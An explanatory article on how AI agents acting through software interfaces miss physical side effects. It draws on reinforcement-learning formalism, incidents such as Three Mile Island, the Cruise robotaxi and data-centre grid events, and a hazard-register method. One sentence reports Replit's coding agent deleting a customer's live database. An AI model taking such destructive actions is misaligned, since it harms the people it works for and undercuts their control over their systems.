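# How AI agents acting through software can track physical side effects their interface omits

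## What a software interface leaves out

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing one action after another in response to what it reads about its surroundings. Many agents act only through software. They write a number into a building controller, call a function that moves a robot arm, or practise in a simulated factory, and then read what the software returns. The physical consequences usually extend beyond what the software reports. A command that lowers an electricity bill may also warm food, wear out a motor or overload a cable, and the agent cannot take these effects into account if the software has no variable for them.

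Everything the agent can read about the world through its software makes up its *interface state*. A *side effect* is a change in the world that the agent causes and that its task did not ask for. An *omitted effect* is a real consequence of an action that does not appear in the interface state. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) explains that side effects arise because an agent's model and objective cover some aspects of the environment while its operation affects others. For example, a self-driving car that minimises travel time will drive fast through puddles and soak people on the pavement. Some side effects do appear in the interface state. A robot's camera image may show a scratch it made on a wall, but the robot carries on because nothing marks scratches as undesirable. If the scratch is an omitted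 effect, marking scratches as undesirable is not enough, because the image does not show it.

### Simulators, digital twins and tool calls

A *simulator* is a program that stands in for the real environment during training or testing, where an agent can make a very large number of mistakes with little consequence. In *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL*, Nan Jiang (2025) distinguishes two uses that people often confuse. Some teams build a close replica of the real system, train an agent in it and deploy the result. Others build a rough sandbox to check that their data collection, learning algorithm and evaluation work together, then discard what the agent learned and train the final version on data from the real system. Omitted effects matter more in the replica, because the agent deployed on the real equipment has trained only with the effects the replica includes.

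Jiang calls the replica a "digital twin", but the term often means, more narrowly, a model of a particular physical system that receives a steady supply of data from that system. The definition in the National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) also requires the twin to be able to predict and to inform decisions. It makes a two-way exchange central, in which measurements correct the model and the model drives changes in the equipment. The live data can make a twin look more complete than it is. Ordinary updating corrects the values of variables the twin already has but doesn't add any that its builders left out. Builders omit some deliberately, since the National Academies want a twin to be fit for the decision at hand, and a twin for energy costs may properly leave out food. In *The philosophical foundations of digital twinning*, Wagg, Burr and colleagues (2025) write that engineering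 models generally simplify, approximate or entirely neglect some part of the physics.

Language models act through *tool calls*. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model emits a structured request with a tool's name and arguments, other code runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. The model receives the tool's schema (a description of its inputs and outputs) and the returned result, but never the code. If a function opens a valve and returns "ok", that "ok" is the model's only evidence about the valve unless it calls another tool to check.

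### An agent in a frozen-food store

In this invented example, an agent runs the refrigeration of a frozen-food store. Its task is to cut the electricity bill, and it chooses a temperature set-point every 15 minutes. It reads one air sensor, the price of power and the power drawn, but not the core temperature of the food or how often the compressor starts.

An obvious plan is to chill the store hard at night, while power is cheap, and let the temperature rise through the evening peak. The plan has some merit because a cold mass of food warms slowly, but its safety depends on the two quantities the agent lacks.

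A thermostat compares the set-point with the air temperature and switches the compressor on and off. In the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto describe the same arrangement for a bioreactor, a vat of nutrients and bacteria. The learning agent picks target temperatures and stirring rates, and lower-level controllers run the heaters and motors to reach them. This division of labour is normal, but in the store it means that nothing the agent reads shows when the compressor starts.

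Researchers usually write such a problem as a *Markov decision process*. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, list five ingredients:

- *S*, the set of states the environment can be in;
- *A*, the set of actions, here the permitted set-points;
- *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the transition function, which gives the probability that the environment moves to state *s*′ when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*;
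- *R*, the reward, a number that the agent receives after each action;
- γ, the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count.

A *policy*, π, is the rule by which an agent chooses actions from what it observes. When the agent observes the whole state, *a* = π(*s*). Training searches for a policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards:

*J*(π) = E[*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …]

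In the store, the reward is the negative of the electricity cost and includes nothing else. If the plant draws 8 kilowatts for a quarter of an hour at 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, the reward is −60 cents.

A Markov state must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. Sutton and Barto point out that this is a restriction on the state, not on the process. The store's three readings don't meet this requirement, because how warm the food will be at six o'clock depends on how warm it has been since noon, and the current air temperature doesn't show that.

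### Two real situations, one interface state

Write *s* for the full state of the real store and *o* for the interface state. The interface is then a function, *o* = obs(*s*), and it discards information: many different real states give the same *o*. Konsta, Lluch Lafuente and Matheja (2024), in *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?*, add exactly such a function to a Markov decision process to get a *partially observable* one (the POMDP of their title). The consequence for a policy that acts on the current reading is immediate:

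if obs(*s*₁) = obs(*s*₂), then π(obs(*s*₁)) = π(obs(*s*₂)).

The store's air sensor could read −18 °C on two afternoons, with power at 30 cents and the plant drawing 8 kilowatts both times. On Monday the food is at −20 °C all the way through, and the compressor is working hard only because someone has had the doors open. On Tuesday a lorry arrived two hours ago with pallets that had stood too long on a warm dock, and their cores are at −11 °C. The interface shows the same state on both days, so the agent has no reason to act differently and raises the set-point to −14 °C for the evening peak each time. This does no harm on Monday, but on Tuesday it takes cooling away from pallets that badly need it.

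The reward does not distinguish the two afternoons either. Da and colleagues write the simulated reward as a function of the simulated observation and the action, *r*(*o*, *a*), so the same action on the same observation earns the same reward. A designer can avoid this by computing the reward from variables the policy does not read, but only if the simulator contains those variables. If it does not, more practice in the simulator does not help. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) uses a driving simulator without emergency vehicles as its example. To an agent trained there, a road with an ambulance looks the same as a road without one, so no amount of simulated driving can teach it to pull over only when there is an ambulance.

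The usual measure of a simulator's failings can miss the problem as well. The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between how a policy performs in simulation and how it performs in reality. Da and colleagues define it as

*G*(π) = ψ_sim(π) − ψ_real(π),

where ψ is any measure of performance, applied in the same way on both sides. Let ψ be the electricity bill. If the simulator predicts the bill perfectly, the gap is zero, and it stays zero while the food thaws. A small gap is good news only about the quantities inside ψ.

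An agent that remembers its past readings can distinguish two situations with the same current reading, but only if the earlier readings differed. Konsta and colleagues give a small example of how much this can help. An agent starts at one of four positions on a line, two on each side of a goal, and each attempted move succeeds half the time. If the agent can read its exact position, it needs 3 steps on average, 2 from an inner position and 4 from an outer one. (Konsta and colleagues print 4, which is the figure for the outer positions alone.) If it can read only its distance from the goal, and not its side, an agent following any fixed rule without memory never reaches the goal from one side or the other. Choosing left or right by coin toss takes 10 steps on average. Memory reduces the average to about 4.74, because a move that increases the distance reveals which side the agent is on.

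In the store, an agent that remembers past readings might be able to detect the warm pallets. They keep the compressor busy, so the last two hours of readings should show the plant using more power than usual to hold the same air temperature. Compressor starts are harder to detect. If the meter reports 15-minute averages, a compressor that runs steadily at half load and one that starts and stops five times can leave nearly the same record, so remembering past readings won't help the agent tell them apart.

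Sensor noise is a separate difficulty from the loss of information described above. *Perseus* (2011), a paper on planning in partly hidden environments, lists both. Information is lost when several states give the same reading, while noise means that one state may give several readings. With noise, obs gives a probability distribution over readings instead of a single reading. Averaging often reduces noise, but averaging air temperatures can't produce a count of compressor starts.

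A simulator fitted to logged readings can also mislead, because when part of the state is hidden, the statistics in the logs depend on the policy that produced them. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, discuss handling hidden states by following some policy, gathering statistics on how one observation leads to the next, and computing the best policy from those. Adopting the new policy then changes the statistics. The store's logs would come from years of an ordinary thermostat holding −18 °C. In those logs the air and food temperatures stay close together, so the air sensor looks like a good stand-in for the food. An agent that swings the set-point up and down breaks that relation.

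### Three kinds of omission

Interfaces lose physical effects in different ways, and it pays to keep them apart because the repairs differ.

Sometimes an interface omits a variable because the system behind it never included it. A satellite navigation system for cars doesn't need the vehicle's height, and Network Rail's *Prevention of Bridge Strikes* (2012), a guide for lorry drivers in Britain, warns that such systems will not avoid low bridges. The route is still a good one by the variables the device represents. Network Rail's *Mind the height* (2026) reports 1,706 bridge strikes in 2025/26, at a cost of around £13.25 million. These figures cover all strikes, so they don't show how many involved drivers following satellite navigation. In the store, the system likewise has no variable for the food's core temperature or for compressor starts.

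Descriptions of software tools also leave out physical side effects. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a shared standard for connecting language models to tools, lets a tool's author attach four yes-or-no hints: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether it is safe to repeat a call with the same arguments, and whether the tool reaches external systems. Unset hints default to the riskiest answer, and the maintainers caution that hints may be false. Even accurate hints would not help much here. The store's set-point tool can correctly be marked safe to repeat, since writing −18 °C twice leaves the same number in the controller as writing it once, but the hints cannot describe what 96 different set-points a day do to a compressor. The additions under discussion in March 2026 mostly concern data security.

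In other cases the variable exists, but its value is wrong or out of date. Transport Scotland's *Strike it Out* tells lorry drivers not to use a sat-nav at all, because it may not hold accurate bridge heights. A wrong height is arguably more dangerous than a missing one, since a driver who knows that the device ignores bridges will look out for them. Adding a missing variable can create this kind of error. Network Rail's *Prevention of bridge strikes* page describes a growing set of data on more than 5,000 low bridges, with a picture of a sat-nav alert, and every entry has to be correct and stay correct. Values can also be out of date because the software checks a device only at intervals and so registers changes late. The store's agent has a wrong or outdated value whenever its one air sensor drifts by two degrees or the reading it acts on is ten minutes old.

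In the last kind, the interface reports a command as though it were a result. A television or air conditioner with an infrared remote control cannot report whether it is on. *Classifying the Internet of Things* (2016), from the makers of the home automation program Home Assistant, explains that the program sends such a device a command and then updates its own record as though the command had worked. The record is wrong if the device has no power, something blocks the receiver, or a person uses the old remote control. Home Assistant labels this an "assumed state", and its current documentation, *State and state object*, still lists a marker for it. Many interfaces make the same assumption without marking it. In the store, the controller may return the −18 °C that the agent has just written while a tripped breaker keeps the compressor off.

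A missing variable needs a new sensor or a model that estimates it from other readings. A wrong value needs calibration, and a stale one needs a time stamp. If the interface reports a command instead of its result, the result needs a measurement that is independent of the software's confirmation. These repairs require knowing what is missing, so the builder starts by listing the effects that the interface omits. The builder then assigns each effect a monetary cost, so that the agent can weigh a spoiled pallet against a few cents saved. Next, the builder adds the effects to the simulator, trains the agent to notice them, and tests it before it controls anything real. Monitoring continues for as long as the agent is connected, because the list is unlikely to be complete.

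## Cases in which omitted physical effects did harm

Omitted effects caused accidents long before anyone connected an AI agent to equipment. In the oldest case below, people read the panel, chose the actions, and made the same mistake an agent makes when it takes "ok" to mean that a valve has moved.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

The second reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, had a relief valve that opened when the cooling water's pressure rose too high and closed once it dropped. A light on the control panel went out when the control system cut the electric power that opened the valve. Operators took this to mean the valve had closed, but nothing on the panel directly showed the valve's position.

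The Kemeny Commission, President Carter's commission of inquiry, traced the history of the light in its October 1979 report. The valve had stuck open once before, about a year earlier, when the control room had no indicator for it. The plant then added the light to supply the missing information, but the light's reading was wrong when the valve stuck open again.

Shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant stopped. Within seconds the pressure in the reactor rose, the relief valve opened and the reactor shut down automatically. The pressure soon fell far enough for the valve to close, and the valve's indicator light went out, but the valve had stuck open and cooling water kept escaping. Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the water. The operators then throttled those pumps because a gauge showed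 a high water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor. A full pressuriser normally meant a full reactor, but not when a valve at the top of the pressuriser was open, and the plant had no instrument that measured the water level over the core. About half the core melted. Little radioactivity reached the surroundings, but the clean-up lasted until 1993 and cost about a billion dollars.

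The valve stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes, and there was evidence the whole time that the indicator light was wrong. The pipe downstream of the valve was hot enough to indicate an open valve under the plant's emergency procedure. The operators discounted this because a valve had been leaking slightly before the accident and they were used to a hot pipe. The tank that collected the escaping water also had gauges, but they were behind the main panel. The leak stopped when a second valve on the same line was shut. By one account, a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested shutting it, and by another, the crew had run out of other ideas.

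### The Cruise robotaxi, 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her too, then stopped. Its software classified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull out of traffic. The taxi began to do so with the woman underneath it.

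Cruise commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which reported in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. One of the taxi's side cameras had the woman's legs in view. The software briefly detected them but did not classify them as part of a person or track them, so they were missing from the list of objects it used to plan its next move. The planning software therefore could not distinguish this collision from a side impact with a clear road under the car, after which pulling over is sensible.

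The taxi dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 miles an hour, and injured her severely. It stopped because its diagnostics registered abnormal wheel speeds, not because it recognised a person. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking.

Cruise's staff learned of the dragging from the car's video within hours, but regulators took longer to get a full account. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise employees tried to play the video in meetings with officials the next day but had connection problems, and that nobody described the dragging aloud. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later. In November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change the software so that they would stay put after such a collision.

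### AI training jobs and the power grid

A company that trains a large AI model gives the job to a scheduler, a program that assigns work to processors. Suppose the scheduler reports only progress, such as the number of training steps finished and the rate at which they finish. An engineer or an agent tuning the job from those figures has no reading of the electricity the site draws from one second to the next. That demand swings up and down in a regular cycle:

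1. Thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) each work on a share of the training data. While they compute, they run near full power, about 700 watts for one Nvidia H100.
2. At the end of the step they have to combine their results. During this exchange they do little computing, and the power of each can fall towards its idle level of about 100 watts.
3. No processor may go on until all have finished the phase, so they all drop together and all climb together.
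4. The next step begins and the cycle repeats, typically every one to ten seconds.

An ordinary cloud data centre doesn't behave like this. As Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026), in *EasyRider*, explain, it runs a vast number of small jobs with staggered starts, and the total changes over minutes or hours. In a training cluster the individual changes add up because they coincide. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters*, calculate the size of the swing as

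Δ*P* = *N*(*P*_full − *P*_idle) / η,

where *N* is the number of GPUs and η is the fraction of the grid's power that reaches them. With η = 0.9, each H100 contributes 667 watts, and 100,000 of them contribute 66.7 megawatts. This is an upper limit. Real processors stay above idle power while they communicate, and small timing differences blur the edges of the cycle. Jensen and colleagues estimate that a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 while communicating.

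An agent can work out the length of a job's cycle from progress figures, but not the size of the swing in power demand. A job that finishes 1,800 steps an hour, for example, has a two-second cycle. If two sites finished their steps at the same rate but only one had batteries to smooth its demand, the scheduler's report would be the same for both.

The frequency of the swing matters as much as its size. Groups of generators in distant parts of a large grid naturally swing against each other, at roughly 0.1 to 0.7 cycles per second (hertz, Hz). Step times of one to ten seconds correspond to 0.1 to 1 Hz, so a training job can push the generators in time with their own motion. In Chaudhary and colleagues' model, the resulting disturbance in grid frequency is proportional to

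Δ*P*₁ *f* / √[(*f*ₖ² − *f*²)² + (2ζ*f*ₖ*f*)²].

Here *f* is the frequency of the training cycle, *f*ₖ is the natural frequency of the generators, ζ is the damping (how fast the motion dies away by itself), and Δ*P*₁ is the part of the swing that varies at *f*. When *f* equals *f*ₖ, the first term under the root is zero, so only damping limits the response.

On a standard test grid with a natural frequency of 0.6 Hz, a damping of 0.05 and a limit of 0.05 Hz on the disturbance, a job with 1.67-second steps may use at most 111,500 GPUs. Lengthening the steps to two seconds raises the maximum to 423,500 GPUs if only the main frequency is counted. But a square-shaped swing in power also contains multiples of its main frequency. If the processors compute for 80 per cent of each step, the component at twice the main frequency is 0.81 times as large as the main one, so a job with 3.33-second steps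 also disturbs the grid at 0.6 Hz.

People commonly adjust batch size, the amount of data processed in each step, to make training faster, but this also changes the step time. An agent tuning batch size for speed would therefore also change how strongly the site affects the grid, and its interface would have no variable for that effect.

Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, point out that the usual GPU monitoring tools sample far more slowly than power changes, so they under-report peaks and hide how power use varies with the phases of the work. Power and temperature limits that depend on these readings can also miss the worst moments.

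#### What instruments on the grid recorded

Chaudhary and colleagues cite measurements from large H100 jobs in which power swung by tens of megawatts per data centre, with cycles lasting from one second to tens of seconds. In Virginia, which has one of the world's densest clusters of data centres, a year of recordings by the utility Dominion contained a cycle of about 0.40 Hz. Engineers first took it for an instability in the grid. The long record showed that it was the load itself going up and down, according to Cheerla and Yogarathnam (2026), in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*

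Oscillations at data centres can also have causes unrelated to training. One at 14.7 Hz, also in Dominion's area, lasted about two hours, and Mughees and colleagues write that people near three substations could see the voltage flicker. The site's owner confirmed that the cause was the input stage of its uninterruptible power supplies, the battery-backed units that keep the computers running through a power failure.

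The evidence that swings in power demand from AI training have already damaged equipment is weak. Jensen and colleagues write that a load oscillating at 0.25 Hz damaged generators hundreds of miles away in 2019, but Chaudhary and colleagues attribute the same disturbance to a steam turbine in Florida. The turbine is the better-supported explanation, because forced oscillations of this kind have historically come from faulty generating equipment. The event does show that a slow oscillation can travel far, since it measured 200 megawatts in Florida and still 50 megawatts in New England. Studies of training loads mostly calculate the danger rather than document damage. In *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026) found in simulation that large enough swings can destabilise a grid that is stable under small disturbances,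 and that the result depends heavily on where the data centre connects.

Operators take the risk from power swings seriously enough to use extra electricity to reduce it. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization* describes a 100-megawatt cluster whose software can run dummy computations during pauses to keep the GPUs busy. An agent told to cut the energy bill would see these computations as pure waste if it had no measurement of the swings.

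#### Sites that did not behave like their models

Grid operators have a similar interface problem because they rely on models to predict how a large site will respond when a short circuit on a power line lowers the voltage for a few hundredths of a second. On 10 July 2024, a group of sites responded in a way the operators had not anticipated.

In *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes an incident that began when a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in the eastern United States. Automatic equipment tried to reconnect the line three times from each end, which produced six short circuits in 82 seconds. The protection system cleared each one correctly, the longest in 66 milliseconds, but about 1,500 megawatts of demand, all from data centres, still dropped off the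 grid.

NERC learned from the owners that the sites had moved to backup power by themselves, without any utility switching them off, and that some had controls that count voltage dips. Such a site typically disconnects from the grid after three dips within a minute and stays off until a person reconnects it. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of load disconnected at that point and stayed off for hours. A model that responds only to the present voltage cannot reproduce this, because the response to the third dip depends on the two before it.

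A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. PJM, which operates the grid across much of the eastern United States, lost about 3,800 megawatts after a single line fault in Northern Virginia, which the protection system again cleared properly. The first 2,970 megawatts disconnected because of the fault. With less power flowing, the voltage rose, and the high voltage caused a second group of sites to disconnect. Cheerla and Yogarathnam conclude that checking a model of each site by itself would miss this cascade, because the second group disconnected in response to the first.

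Both events were near misses, and neither caused a blackout. In 2024 operators had to lower the voltage, and in 2026 PJM restored the balance of supply and demand within nine minutes, when it was allowed thirty. The sites' own protection systems caused both events, and swings in power demand from training played no part. From inside a data centre, such an event can look like a success because the computers keep running. Power Magazine, a trade publication, notes that the strain on the grid does not appear as a problem in the site's own event log.

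The grid operator has the opposite gap, because its meters measure a site's current but not its computing work. *Data Center Load Reductions* (Albustami, Taha and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in a simplified model in which conditions change slowly, measurements at the point where a site joins the grid cannot distinguish a switch to backup power from a drop in computing work. A site with 80 per cent of its equipment connected and full demand draws the same current as a fully connected site with 80 per cent demand. The two can differ in the first moments of a disturbance, because a switch cuts the current almost at once while a change in computing work has to pass through the power electronics. A recorder can capture this difference if it is fast enough and its noise is low enough. Otherwise the operator needs data on the computing work from inside the site.

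#### How well anyone has tested the models

Cheerla and Yogarathnam examined 160 documents and graded each by the strongest evidence it offered, from measurements on the grid down to simulation alone. They found two published comparisons between a standard library model and measured events at data centres, and both reported a mismatch.

In the first, a site of about 200 megawatts stayed connected while the voltage at its main switchboard fell to half. Its current doubled from 1,400 to 2,800 amperes, as expected of equipment that keeps its power constant. The typical model did not match that behaviour. In the second, the model's default settings gave a current that was off by 112 per cent in a deep voltage dip and by 22 per cent in a shallow one. Fitting the settings to each event reduced the errors to 9 and 6.6 per cent, but nobody tested a fitted version on a different event.

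Cheerla and Yogarathnam use an invented site to show why that last test is the one that matters. They fitted a model to two voltage dips, with an error of about 1 per cent on each, and then fixed its settings. It predicted the site's response to a third dip well, but the good fit to the first two did not reveal that it would fail in other cases. On a fourth dip, at a voltage between those of the two fitted dips, it predicted that 40 per cent of the load would disconnect when the true figure was about 75. It also failed badly on two dips in quick succession, because the first dip changed how the site responded to the second and the model did not account for this.

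The review found no publicly available study that had successfully tested a fixed model of a specific data centre against a measured event that the model's builders had set aside. It also paired each of eight types of model with each of eight kinds of behaviour. Of the 64 combinations, 18 had no study and 13 were beyond what the model could represent. Of the remaining 33, 25 were not based on any electrical measurement of the thing modelled. One person did the grading. The findings cover only public evidence, which is what most planners have, though utilities may hold unpublished comparisons.

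EirGrid, which operates Ireland's grid, already uses such models, submitted by data centres, to calculate how much data-centre demand the country can accept. Its procedure does not require anyone to compare the models with a measured response. Even an accurate model can go out of date. Some sites changed how they count dips after the recent events, so models fitted before the change no longer describe how those sites behave.

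### The Stockholm café, 2026

In 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by letting them run small businesses, put an AI manager in charge of a café in Stockholm. The manager ordered 120 eggs, although the kitchen had no stove.

A grocery order requires a product, a quantity and a delivery address, and the supplier has no reason to ask how the customer will cook. A confirmation would therefore be truthful without showing whether the eggs were of any use. The supplier delivered perishable food to a kitchen with no stove, where it could not be cooked in the usual way. Anyone in the room could have seen the problem without an instrument.

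The order alone does not show why the agent went wrong. The agent may never have received a description of the kitchen, or it may have had one and failed to connect it with the eggs. An equipment list would fix only the first problem. The harm was trivial, but the same kind of mistake could be serious in a business that orders chemicals or medicines.

### What the cases share and where they differ

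In each case, someone could have measured or looked up the missing fact. The pipe at Three Mile Island was hot, and the taxi's camera had the woman's legs in view. Recorders on Dominion's grid picked up the 0.40 Hz cycle, the data-centre owners knew about their dip counters, and someone could have inspected the café's kitchen. But the information either did not reach the person or system choosing the action, or did not influence the choice.

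These cases need different repairs. At Three Mile Island, the panel needed a reading of the valve itself. Cruise already had the sensor, but needed software that retained what it recorded, or a rule to stay put when in doubt. The grid is harder because the effect arises from many machines acting at once. Even with perfect monitoring of its own equipment, a scheduler watching one GPU could miss a swing in the whole cluster's power draw, and a data centre could miss the cascade it helps to start. The reactor's operators also had more than two hours to question the indicator light, while the taxi had only seconds to act.

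These cases are a selection of reported failures, so they can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen. Investigators write about severe or instructive accidents, companies choose what to disclose, and operators often set a minimum size for the events they report. For example, Cheerla and Yogarathnam cite a Texas series of 32 events, all of 100 megawatts or more, 28 of which involved cryptocurrency mining. Estimating a rate would also require a count of the times the same equipment met the same conditions and nothing went wrong, and nobody has published such a count for agents.

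Most reported incidents with AI agents have damaged data rather than physical things. In a typical example, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database in July 2025. This pattern is weak evidence that agents are safe around equipment, since most of them have so far worked on code and documents. Deleted data also tends to leave a trace in software that the agent and its owner already use. A worn compressor or a pallet that thawed and refroze may leave no trace there, so physical harm is probably under-reported, to an unknown extent.

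## How to list the effects an interface omits

An *effects register* is a written list of an agent's actions, their possible physical effects, and how someone could observe each effect. The builder makes one by working backwards from the harms that would matter, comparing the simulator with the equipment, and then going through the agent's tools one at a time. These passes overlap, so an effect missed in one may turn up in another.

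### Work backwards from the losses

STPA (system-theoretic process analysis) is a hazard analysis method that the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson has developed since 2004. Older methods mostly look for parts that could break. Leveson designed STPA to also catch accidents in which every part works as specified, and many omitted effects arise this way. In the frozen-food store, the thermostat, the air sensor and the compressor can all work correctly while a warm pallet thaws.

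The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose brake pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals survived in the real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop. The simulator's software left out this cue, so pilots braked harder and for longer than they needed to. The better repair was to add the dip, because pilots would still have braked too hard with stronger pedals.

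The analysis has four steps:

1. Name the losses, meaning harm to anything that somebody with a stake in the system values. Then name the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst surroundings. For the store, one loss is spoiled food and one hazard is "the core of the food is warmer than −15 °C". "The compressor fails" is a cause and belongs in step 4.
2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands what, and what information comes back.
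3. For each command, work out when it would be unsafe.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about, and how equipment could fail to carry out a safe one.

Much of the register comes from step 2. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026) separates a digital twin's "representation", which the agent reads, from its "services", which the agent can call. For an agent that works through a twin, listing both gives the two halves of the diagram. Leveson and Thomas derive the feedback a controller needs from its responsibilities. An aircraft's brake controller has to pulse the brakes in a skid, so it must know when the aircraft is skidding, which requires the wheel speeds. If nothing reports the feedback a controller needs, the interface omits an effect. The store's agent, for example, has to keep the food frozen, so it must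 know the food's core temperature, but nothing reports it.

For step 3, the slides *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* list four ways in which a command can be hazardous. In the store they might look like this:

- The agent does not give a command that safety requires. Warm pallets arrive and it leaves the set-point where it was.
- It gives an unsafe command, such as raising the set-point while a core is at −11 °C.
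- It gives a safe command too early or too late. It waits for cheap power before it cools a warm delivery.
- It stops too soon or carries on too long. It ends the extra cooling when the air is cold enough, although the cores are not.

The condition attached to each command is essential, because raising the set-point is harmless on the Monday of the earlier example but harmful on the Tuesday.

Step 4 depends on the controller's *process model*, its picture of the thing it controls. In *STPA intro*, Thomas (2018) says this model includes the current state, the ways the state can change, and the relations that should hold among the variables. The model goes wrong when feedback is false, late or absent, as when the light at Three Mile Island led operators to believe wrongly that a valve had closed. A trained policy may have no process model that anyone can read, but the analyst can still ask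 what information the policy would need to act safely and whether its inputs contain it.

Leveson and Thomas note that the control structure used in STPA does not typically capture purely physical relations, such as how close two components are or how fire spreads. So someone should also walk round the site and trace the heat, water, noise, weight and electric current from each machine to anything they could harm.

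### Compare the simulator with the equipment

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, sort the differences between a simulated and a real environment by four parts of a Markov decision process. Their examples for language-model agents come from software and include typing errors, duplicate tools, time-outs and hidden fees. The same four parts work as a checklist for physical equipment.

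- *Observation.* The simulator reports the average air temperature of the store. The real sensor hangs beside the cooling fan and reads colder than the air around the top shelves.
- *Action.* In the simulator a new set-point takes effect at once. A real compressor may have to rest for several minutes between starts, so the command waits.
- *Transition.* The simulated store always cools at the same rate. In the real one, frost builds up on the cooling coil, and the same command from the same air temperature cools the room more slowly.
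- *Reward.* The simulated reward is the electricity bill. The real owner also pays for discarded food and for a new compressor.

Liu and colleagues report that GPT-5's error rate in tool calls rose from 13.5 per cent with English instructions to 28.5 per cent with Chinese ones. Models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but copied a value in the user's language where the tool expected English. Units can cause the same kind of mistake in physical devices. If an agent enters "−18", meaning Celsius, on a thermostat set to Fahrenheit, the thermostat will accept it and set the target to about −28 °C.

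### Label every tool by its effects

Many tools already carry the Model Context Protocol's four hints, so a builder can begin with those. A client (the program that connects a model to its tools) can use them to decide how careful to be:

- If a tool is *read-only*, the client may skip the confirmation dialog.
- If it is *destructive*, the client can show a warning first.
- If it is *idempotent* (safe to repeat), the client can retry after a failure.
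- If it is *open-world* (in touch with outside systems), the client can treat its output with suspicion.

The hints are advisory because the tool's supplier writes them and the protocol cannot check them against what the tool does. The July 2026 specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, a co-creator of the protocol, asked how a client could use a flag it knew it could not trust. According to Model Context Protocol, the resulting compromise leaves each client to decide how much to rely on a hint. A guarantee has to come from something that can enforce it, which for the store could be a thermostat that rejects any set-point above a fixed limit.

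The hints do not cover heat and wear, but an organisation that runs both the tools and the client can add its own labels for them. The protocol lets a tool carry custom fields, and one could hold the tool's rows from the effects register. Off-the-shelf clients will ignore a field they do not recognise.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose a finer scale, which grades each call by whether its effects can be reversed:

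- R0: the call only reads.
- R1: the user or agent can restore the earlier state exactly.
- R2: they can make up for the change, and accept a limited difference that remains.
- R3: the default for a destructive change inside a closed system, when a tool has hints but no label of its own.
- R4: the call delivers content to outsiders, or nobody has classified it.

Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools. They could compare 481 of these labels with the tools' own hints, and found 118 disagreements. In 33 of those, the hints implied a milder class than the draft label. The draft labels are uncertain too. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, only 75 stayed the same and 67 became more severe. A builder who labels tools alone should expect a colleague to disagree with many of the labels.

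#### Reversible in software, irreversible in the store

In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, an earlier state can be restored exactly only if someone recorded it in full, the agent or its user can write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Suppose the store's agent raises the set-point from −18 °C to −14 °C and puts it back three hours later. The controller's log holds the old value, the agent has permission to write it, and no outsider saw the new one, so the change is R1 if we consider only the software. The pallet fails the same test because nobody recorded its core temperature and no tool can set it. If the food thawed, freezing it again will not repair its texture or remove the bacteria that grew in the meantime.

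Undoing a command can even add to the damage. If an agent raises the set-point ten times and reverses each change, the software ends up exactly as it was, but the compressor has started up to ten extra times. Conversely, a permanent change to the software may do no physical harm. If the agent deletes a cooling schedule that nobody backed up, the schedule can't be recovered, but the food is fine as long as the thermostat holds −18 °C.

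Waghmare and Sufi tested recovery only on software, using files, databases and drafts in web browsers. The register therefore needs a separate judgement of whether each physical effect can be reversed. Air temperature returns to its earlier level by itself, and defrosting removes frost but uses some heat, while wear only accumulates.

### A register for the frozen-food store

The procedure might give these six rows for the store. The delays are rough estimates, which an engineer who knows the plant should replace.

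| Action | Omitted effect | Delay | Physical reversibility | Possible sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the set-point for the evening peak | Food cores warm, and warm pallets may thaw | Hours | Temperature recovers; thaw damage does not | Probe inside a test pack |
| Change the set-point often | More compressor starts, hence wear | Months | None, short of new parts | Start counter on the motor |
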